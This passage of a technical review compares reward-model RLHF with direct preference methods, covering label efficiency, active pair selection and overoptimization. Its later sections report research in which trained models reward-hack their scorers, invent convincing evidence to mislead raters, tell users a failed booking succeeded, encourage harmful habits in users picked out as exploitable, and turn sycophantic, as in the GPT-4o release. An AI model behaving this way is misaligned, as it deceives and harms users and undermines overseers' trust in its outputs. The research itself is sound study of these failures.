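The final test should also be independent of the source of the labels. When Oh and colleagues trained policies on verdicts from DeBERTa, a small, weak judge, the policies often won more than 90% of that judge's comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

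### Labels gathered 64 at a time

Asghari and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, report the largest saving in labels. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their reward models start from the same network. They use 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and math, with one comparison per prompt. A simulator stands in for the human raters. The team compared four algorithms:

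- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons on outputs from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects comparisons in blocks of 25,600. After each block, it trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far, and that policy writes the outputs for the next block.
- Online RLHF adjusts the existing reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons.
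- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with an added measure of the reward model's uncertainty, which decides which pairs to ask about.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Both win rates are against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

This tenfold saving is over offline RLHF, which also has a reward model, and not over methods without one. In another arm of the study, Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy online without a reward model. Their best version beat offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF. Fresh labels without a reward model were therefore more useful than stale labels with one, and adding a reward model made fresh labels more useful still. This directly supports premise 3, although the team gives few details of the versions without a reward model.

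In each round of the online algorithms, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares one pair per prompt. The reward model learns from those 64 comparisons. It then scores all 1,024 responses, plus another 1,024 that the policy writes for 64 unlabeled prompts. The total is 2,048 scored responses, or 32 per comparison.

The policy trains on two pairs of responses per prompt. For a labeled prompt, these are the labeled pair and the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For an unlabeled prompt, the highest-scoring response is paired with the lowest, and the second-highest with the second-lowest. The simulator has therefore labeled only about a quarter of the 256 pairs in a round, and even for those the update uses the reward model's probability instead of the simulator's label.

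Offline RLHF scores far fewer responses with its reward model than information-directed exploration does. Its policy generates only two responses per prompt during training, so with 200,000 labels it scores at most about 400,000 responses. Information-directed exploration has scored about 640,000 by the time it has used 20,000 labels. Part of the saving in labels may therefore come from extra sampling, which an offline method could also do. Asghari and colleagues do not report testing an offline version that trains on the best and worst of 16 responses.

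### Asking where the ensemble disagrees

To choose informative pairs, the algorithm needs to distinguish between two reasons the reward model might predict 50%. The two summaries may be equally good, in which case 50% is the right prediction however much the model has learned, and another label would improve it little. Or the model may not have learned which summary people would prefer.

Asghari and colleagues separate these cases with an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks on top of the reward model. Each member adds the output of a network with fixed random weights to the output of one that learns from the comparisons. The members come to agree on the kinds of pairs they have learned about but continue to disagree elsewhere because their random weights differ. The ensemble increases the reward model's size by less than 5%.

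The 16 responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm selects the pair with the highest variance in predictions for human labeling. Suppose all 100 members predict 50% for one pair, but for a second pair, 50 members predict 90% and 50 predict 10%. Both pairs average 50%, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the algorithm would choose the second pair over the first.

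In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so a label on that pair would be almost useless. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

### The term that prevents a late collapse

Online RLHF had a problem that a label count doesn't show. After a certain number of batches, the policy's win rate dropped sharply. Asghari and colleagues fixed this with a small positive number, ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. For a response *y* compared with *y′*, the policy update becomes

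$$\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\, \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

where *P* is the reward model's prediction and π̄ is a moving average of recent versions of the policy. The KL penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it eventually goes from the starting model.

Without the nudge, the summaries with scores of 2.0 and 1.0 get reinforcement signals of +0.23 and −0.23. A nudge of 0.02, for example, would raise these to +0.25 and −0.21. Keeping an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate also helped with the collapse, but both gave worse policies than the nudge did.

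Asghari and colleagues don't explain why such a small change works. One possible reason is that the policy samples each token from its five most probable choices. Making a losing response less probable shifts some probability to tokens outside those five, which the reward model never scores. Offline DPO has a similar weakness, since it can move probability to outputs that nobody compared. A small reward for every sampled response would pull probability back towards text that the reward model scores.

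### How far to trust the tenfold and thousandfold figures

The choices in this study come from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses and picks the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so its choices follow exactly the formula that the smaller reward models assume, though real raters' choices may not. The same simulator also computes the win rates, so a policy can raise its win rate by matching any quirks the simulator has.

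The authors tuned every algorithm themselves by trial and error. This is a particular concern for the algorithm without a reward model, because another team might have found a better version of it.

They also project that a million labels would match a billion under offline RLHF, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, they fitted each algorithm's win rate *w* after *n* labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

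and extended the curves. The constant *a* is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and *b* sets how quickly losses become rarer. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, *b* must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF, and must stay so. A billion labels is also 5,000 times the 200,000 in the study, so the projection depends on an offline curve that nobody has observed over most of that range.

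Savings in labels can also sound more impressive than the matching gain in quality. If *b* were 0.1, ten times as many labels would cut the policy's losses by only a fifth, say from 30% of comparisons to 24%. A reported tenfold saving could then mean that an algorithm raised the win rate from 70% to 76% with the same number of labels.

Even a tenfold reduction in labels would save $18,000 to $126,000, based on 180,000 fewer comparisons at the prices Liu and colleagues paid. But collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 requires 313 rounds in sequence. At five minutes a round, training would wait 26 hours for labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that teams often build their comparison datasets in advance and send them out for labeling in bulk, which rules out this kind of querying.

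### A fixed budget spent on a scorer

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) test premise 3 more directly in *D2PO* by counting trusted labels and asking whether a scorer should learn from them too. They hypothesized that a generation-verification gap appears when labels are few.

In their method, the policy writes pairs of responses, a scorer picks the winner of each pair, and DPO trains the policy on the results. At intervals, the algorithm sends some recent pairs to the trusted source for labeling. The scorer learns only from trusted labels, while the policy learns from both trusted labels and the scorer's. In most of the experiments, the scorer labeled 16 pairs for each new trusted label.

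The researchers began with a simpler comparison, in which every method had the same 50,000 trusted labels and any reward model stayed fixed during policy training. They used four artificial tasks with known scores: using many different nouns, using as many of 30 given words as possible, writing text that a larger language model finds more probable than a smaller one does, and working through arithmetic step by step. Higher scores are better in every column, and a perfect arithmetic answer scores zero.

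| Use of 50,000 labels | Nouns | Given words | Model contrast | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labeled pairs | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO on new pairs labeled by a reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Adding a reward model and fresh outputs to DPO improved results on all four tasks with no extra labels. PPO used the same kind of reward model and did worse than plain DPO on two of them. A reward model could therefore improve results from the same labels, but only with a suitable training method.

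The savings varied when budgets were smaller and the scorer kept learning. On the task with given words, D2PO needed about 100 new labels to reach a score for which online DPO on trusted labels alone needed 300. But every run had already used 1,600 labels for its starting models, so the totals are about 1,700 and 1,900. Singhal and colleagues found that this head start did not change how the methods ranked. D2PO also reached high scores sooner on the noun task and finished higher on the model-contrast task, but showed no clear gain in arithmetic.

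The study also compared kinds of scorer. A separate copy of the model, trained with DPO on the trusted labels and scoring by its implicit reward, did about as well as a reward model with its own scoring layer. The policy's own implicit reward gave the best result on the model-contrast task but mostly did worse, and on two tasks training with it failed to converge. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the policy becomes a worse scorer when it trains on its own noisy labels. If so, the benefit comes more from keeping the scorer separate from the policy than from the scoring layer that defines an explicit reward model.

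The trusted labels came from rules or other models' probabilities on the artificial tasks, and from GPT-4 or a large reward model in the more realistic chat tests, so none came from people. With 500 new GPT-4 labels, which cost $60, D2PO improved its training score more than the alternatives did, but the researchers saw no consistent pattern on AlpacaEval. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reran D2PO with a newer Llama model and found it competitive with online DPO using a small ready-made reward model. That comparison doesn't hold the number of labels equal, because the ready-made model had already been trained on its own data.

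### Choosing labels without a separate reward model

If most of the saving comes from choosing better comparisons for people to label, a direct method could do the same. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy itself to choose them. In each round, the policy generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. The method selects 50 of these for labeling, and DPO then trains the policy on the labeled pairs.

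The selection score has the same form as the exploration bonus that Zhang and colleagues add to online DPO, but it describes each pair by the difference between the two responses' gradients instead of their features. The gradient of a response's implicit reward shows how to change each parameter to raise that reward. A pair therefore gets a high score if learning from it would change the policy in ways that earlier labels have not. Lin and colleagues compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers to make the calculation feasible.

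ActiveDPO produced higher-scoring responses than random selection and two other selection rules across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. The labels and the final scores both came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Every method tested used DPO, so the experiment shows that a direct method can choose its labels well, but it doesn't show how such a method would compare with a reward model given the same number of labels.

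The researchers also found that the best data depends on the policy. They gave two copies of Gemma different initial training and then trained each on three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best result for one copy and the worst for the other. Labels selected for one policy may therefore be less useful for the next.

### When random pairs do as well

Oh and colleagues found much less benefit from selection. They tested active preference learning, which picks the prompts where the policy's responses vary most and then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. It had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, across models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and several judges. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took about 20 times as long.

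Active selection did help on Gemma-2B, where random selection sometimes led to collapse. With one judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points after random selection (standard deviation 15.9 across runs) but hardly changed after active selection. The policy's win rate did not show a matching improvement.

These results are consistent with *ActiveDPO*, in which Lin and colleagues tested the same rule and found it worse than random on Llama-2. The results suggest that a wide gap is a good reason to request a label early in training, when the implicit reward is often wrong. Later, a wide gap usually means the policy already ranks the pair correctly, so it learns nothing from the label.

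D2PO mostly used the opposite rule, choosing the pairs with the narrowest gap for labeling, but Singhal and colleagues found that random selection generally performed about the same. A narrow gap can mean either that the two responses are close in quality or that the scorer doesn't know enough to separate them. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble distinguishes these cases. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so their result doesn't show whether an ensemble would beat random selection in their setup.

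Adaptive pairing looks much better in a simulation that Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025). They gave 100 items hidden scores and tried to recover them from noisy comparisons. Their best method pairs items whose outcome is most uncertain under the current estimates, by maximizing *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted win probability. To reach the same accuracy, this method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500.

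That is a saving of about 86%, but the simulation involves no text. Each item's score is unrelated to the others, so comparing two items provides no information about a third that resembles them. A reward model generalizes between similar responses, so random pairs waste fewer labels than in the simulation.

### Uncertainty in the wrong place

A method can also waste labels on cases that are uncertain but unimportant. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) shows this in mazes and simulated robots. The learner starts with a large log of past movements without rewards. It gets exact rewards for a few of them and fits a reward model, which estimates the remaining rewards before policy training.

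Zhang and colleagues' proof splits an upper bound on the policy's shortfall into two parts. One depends only on the log, so no choice of labels can change it. The other is the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the situations that the best policy would visit. Uncertainty about a dead end that a good policy never enters therefore doesn't matter. Their method, SURE, scores each possible query as

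$$\rho \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty and ρ estimates how likely the movement is to lead somewhere valuable. If σ² is 1, a movement with ρ = 0.02 scores 0.01, while an equally uncertain one with ρ = 0.001 scores only 0.0005.

For each rule, the table shows the share of the log that needed labels for the policy to earn 95% of what it would earn if every reward were known.

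| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random. Asghari and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it collects labels only for responses from the current policy. SURE's savings may not carry over to language models, because its labels are exact numbers, while a human comparison is noisy and only ranks two outputs.

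### A reward model that selects prompts for DPO

A reward model can also save labels without ever judging a training pair. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use one to decide which prompts deserve labels and then train the policy with ordinary DPO. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model predicts how often each would beat each of the others. The **preference variance** is the variance of those predictions:

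$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

If all five responses are about equally good, every prediction is near 50% and the variance is near zero. If three are equally good and two are equally terrible, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs have predictions near 0% or 100%, and the variance is about 12 × 0.25 / 20, or 0.15. Guo and colleagues prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of this variance, so prompts with little variance can change the policy only slightly. Razin, Wang and colleagues' result on reward variance in reinforcement learning has the same exponent.

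In the main test, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained on either the full UltraFeedback dataset or the 10% of prompts with the highest preference variance. The smaller set gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.0%, while the full set peaked at 36.5%. After correcting for response length, the figures were 34.3% and 32.5%. In a separate test on half of each dataset, selecting prompts with reward models of 1 or 3 billion parameters gave results close to those from a reward model with 8 billion.

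The saving is less certain than it looks because the main test compares the best 10% with the full set but not with a random 10%, and some of the benefit could come from shorter training. When Guo and colleagues compared the top half of the prompts with a random half, using labels from the reward model, the top half scored 0.2 to 3.4 points higher after length correction.

The 10% doesn't include the data used to train the reward model that made the selection. Developers need to count that data too unless they already have a reward model.

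The UltraFeedback labels came from GPT-4, as *D2PO* explains, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) lists the dataset as synthetic. This test is therefore not one of the rare ones that use real raters, although Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human.

### What makes a human label worth more

Liu and colleagues used people to build the data for Skywork-Reward-V2, and they measured how much the care taken over each label affected the reward models' average benchmark scores. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs from public sources didn't improve on the reward model they started with. After people and language models had checked and filtered the data, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Those pairs were 1.8% of a mixture of 16 million.

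In a smaller experiment, using only language models to check a batch of new pairs raised the average score by 0.1 points over the starting model. When people did the checking, the gain was 2.3 points. Language models did 0.9 points better when their instructions included similar examples that people had already labeled.

The way people worked also made a large difference. The same annotators labeled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions:

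| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| Also a strict procedure, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. The gain of 3.2 is well beyond that range. An annotator who has to look up facts or have an assistant run code probably needs more time per pair, so the advantage would be smaller for the same number of annotator hours than for the same number of labels.

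Liu and colleagues also focused labeling on the reward model's weak spots. For each human-labeled pair that the model ranked wrongly, they retrieved eight similar unlabeled pairs for language models to label. For a pair that it ranked correctly with 90% confidence, they retrieved only one. This is a simpler way to find weak spots than using an ensemble, and it relies on known mistakes instead of disagreement between models.

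These results are better evidence about how to use a label budget than about which method should receive it. Accurate labels should help DPO too, and the curation experiments didn't train a policy directly on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues found that higher benchmark scores don't guarantee a better policy. The best equal-budget evidence with human training labels is therefore still Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment, although GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the finished summaries.

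## How policies exploit reward models, direct losses and human raters

Careful labeling makes a reward model more accurate on ordinary outputs, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which tends to include outputs the reward model overrates. Premise 4 is that developers can contain the resulting damage. That damage has to be compared with what a policy can exploit in direct losses and human raters.

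### Why high scores contain more error

A reward model's score is the output's true score plus an error. An output can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so picking the top scorer selects for error as well as quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the proportions for true scores and errors that are independent and normally distributed. If an output scores *s* points above the average, its expected true advantage is only

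$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 100 samples scores about 3.5 points above the average, and half of that lead is error.

In this simple case the scores are too optimistic, but stronger selection never makes the outputs worse. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the outputs that people compared. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give credit for length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. They expect errors of this kind to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

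### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Measuring those declines with people would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in their place. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers set aside a tenth of them for testing, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimized policies against these smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

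$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. A larger α makes the true score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve is *d* − 0.1*d*². The true score is 1.6 at a distance of 2, peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5, and falls back to zero at 10, where the policy is no better than the model it started from. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, a distance of about 3.2.

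For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. Distances aren't directly comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the reward model's score instead of distance.

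Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy was no quicker to exploit the reward model. But Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes, and they warn that the trends might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward model.

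### Measurements on newer models

The 2022 study used GPT-3 models and found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true gain with *M* comparisons followed a straight line when plotted against √(log *M*).

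This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The exact form is less certain than the slowness, because a straight line in log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

Their theory also limits how far optimization is worth taking. In a simplified model where the true scores of responses are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the gain over the starting policy is at most

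$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence the policy may use and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger *p* means that comparisons carry over better from one prompt to another. Once *K* passes log(1 + 2*pM*), moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. For Stiennon and colleagues' 65,000 comparisons, that point is at a KL divergence of 11.8 if *p* is 1, and 7.2 if *p* is 0.01. Nobody knows *p* for a real system, so the formula is more useful for planning changes: ten times as many comparisons justify a KL divergence about 2.3 higher. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels and actual policy training to future work.

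*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also found a split between measured and true scores when three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses. The standard Bradley-Terry model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored those picks lowest. The gold model gave its highest scores to the responses picked by a Bayesian version of the reward model.

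In the most extreme case, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies on the scores of process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. With one of them, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while the policy's accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%. With another, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper also rephrased a policy's solutions to see how much of the reward depended on style. The reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from the wording.

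### Decline without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is vulnerable to overoptimization even though it has no separate scorer for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each with seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

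As the constraint loosened and the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the policies often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in *d* fitted them about equally well, so the fit doesn't show that the causes are the same as in reinforcement learning. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately. IPO resisted the decline better than the other losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

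Training against a fixed reward model pushes the policy toward outputs that the model overrates. A direct loss instead fits the policy to the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline under direct losses to poor coverage, since many policies fit the same comparisons equally well, including some that mostly produce responses nobody compared.

A reward model fitted to the same comparisons can also give any score to responses outside them. But those scores change the policy only after reinforcement learning has sampled and scored such responses, and developers can look at the scores first. With a direct loss, the comparisons leave the policy's own probabilities for those responses unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial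 probability to sequences that weren't in the data, while the two compared sequences became less probable.

Length is again a feature that policies can overuse. The smaller models relied on it much more than the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the relationship between distance and win rate, but the decline remained, so length can't fully explain it. The usual training statistics were also poor predictors of the decline. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward correlated much with the win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both. A developer who uses DPO therefore needs to test the policy's outputs to find out when to stop training.

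### Raters who approve wrong answers

In all of these studies except the last, a gold model or a known correct answer served as the ground truth. When people supply the labels, the policy can also exploit their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real raters on tasks with verifiable answers. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

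For question answering, the researchers used learned reward models to train policies, one fitted to judgments that people had made without a time limit and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because their raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own. It agreed with the raters almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as the raters agreed with one another (0.63).

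After training, 35 people had three minutes to evaluate each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to evaluate each program. They were paid more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows how much their approval rose and how often they accepted wrong outputs.

| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
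|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from untimed judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs had hardly become more correct. On question answering, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests, even though those tests were not part of training. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

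These policies never received a live human rating. In the question-answering runs they exploited a reward model, and the same arguments then persuaded people, probably because the reward model had learned from human judgments what people find convincing. A reward model that predicted the raters more accurately would not help. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the weakness lay in the reward. Training against reward models fitted to careful judgments or to quick votes raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 24 points in both cases, so giving labelers more time did not solve the problem here.

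### Thumbs-up feedback as a target

The policy usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its outputs. But when a chatbot learns from its own users' reactions, the conversation contains clues about the person who will give the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this case without a learned reward model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a direct loss that needs only examples labeled good or bad, not paired comparisons. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

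The live feedback came from language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful habits, and it learned to encourage those habits. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training.

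The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users give high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when that share was 2%, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A developer who looked only at average behavior could easily miss the problem.

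A reward model might not have prevented this, and Williams and colleagues did not test one. It might have missed a pattern that involved so few people, or it might have learned the pattern from the same clues in the conversation. The users in the study were designed to be exploitable, so the study shows what a policy can learn from such feedback but doesn't measure how many real people would give it.

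A related problem reached users on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI completed the release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

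OpenAI doesn't specify how it turned the ratings into a reward. Its description of the procedure suggests a learned model, because the policy writes new responses during reinforcement learning and the reward signals score them. No user has rated those responses, so something has to predict how a user would rate them. If OpenAI did use a learned reward model, that model had learned an unwanted preference from real feedback. But the same update made several other changes, including to how the policy used its memory of past conversations, so the episode can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

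Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the policy looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was a particularly weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had been used in the training reward.

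Rewards meant to reduce sycophancy can make a model too ready to disagree. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a training run that rewarded correct true-or-false verdicts for this purpose. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%.

### Fresh labels and where to spend them

The most direct remedy for an outdated reward model is to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest outputs. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without these new judgments by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Human error could not have caused this failure, because the labels came from a program that had access to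 the true game score.

The standard method instead spread the comparisons throughout training, with more at the beginning. When the agent had played twice as long, new labels arrived at about half the rate. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for situations that appeared only later.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much such updates could help reinforcement learning. If training covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, their formula predicts an extra true score of

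$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 4, one stage gives a true score of 1.2, two stages give 2.6 and four give 4.0. The formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the stages' distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it with real updates. They point out that updates do nothing about the ordinary selection of random errors described above, and that the formula must fail once the stages become too short.

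Each round also requires a new batch of labels and another training run. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which outputs people should label if they can correct the scorer only once before the final training run. Labeling the starting model's typical outputs can miss the errors that matter, as a simple case shows.

Suppose the starting model writes a bad response once in 1,000 attempts. A bad response has a true score of −1, but the scorer gives it +1, while every good response correctly gets 0. The scorer looks excellent on typical outputs, with a mean squared error of only 0.004, and 100 labels would most likely include no bad response at all. Optimizing the policy against this scorer with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad response by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the policy writes one 96% of the time.

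In this example, the optimal policy shifts to bad responses despite the KL penalty, because the shift adds 0.96 points from the scorer and only 0.64 points of penalty. A heavier penalty would prevent the shift but would also hold back useful changes.

The proposed remedy is to train a draft policy against the flawed scorer and have people label mostly that policy's outputs, with extra weight on the less probable ones. The draft policy already produces many of the overrated responses, so the labels cover cases where the scorer needs correcting. In a version of the example with many different bad responses, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed no longer grows as bad responses become rarer under the starting model. The result requires the true scores to be fairly close to the scorer's, which a developer usually can't check. In experiments on writing clinical notes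 and on an artificial sycophancy task, corrections based on these labels reduced the exploitation, while corrections based on the starting model's outputs left it in place.

### Ensembles, penalties and early stopping

Developers can also make a reward model more cautious without new labels, for example by combining the scores of an ensemble. Christiano and colleagues averaged the scores of three reward models. A stricter rule takes the lowest score. If the three models give an output 3, 1 and 0 points, the average is 1.3 but the minimum is 0, so the policy gains little from fooling just one model when the minimum is used.

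An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If labelers consistently favor long answers, every model trained on their choices will probably do the same, so the models will agree with one another. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found benefits from ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of one that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

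The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting policy, but not the true score. The policy stopped moving sooner, so the penalty affected quality much like ending the run early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found a clearer benefit from the KL penalty when it compared the penalty with an entropy bonus, which doesn't refer to the starting policy. With the entropy bonus, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely, at distances that did not cause an immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable.

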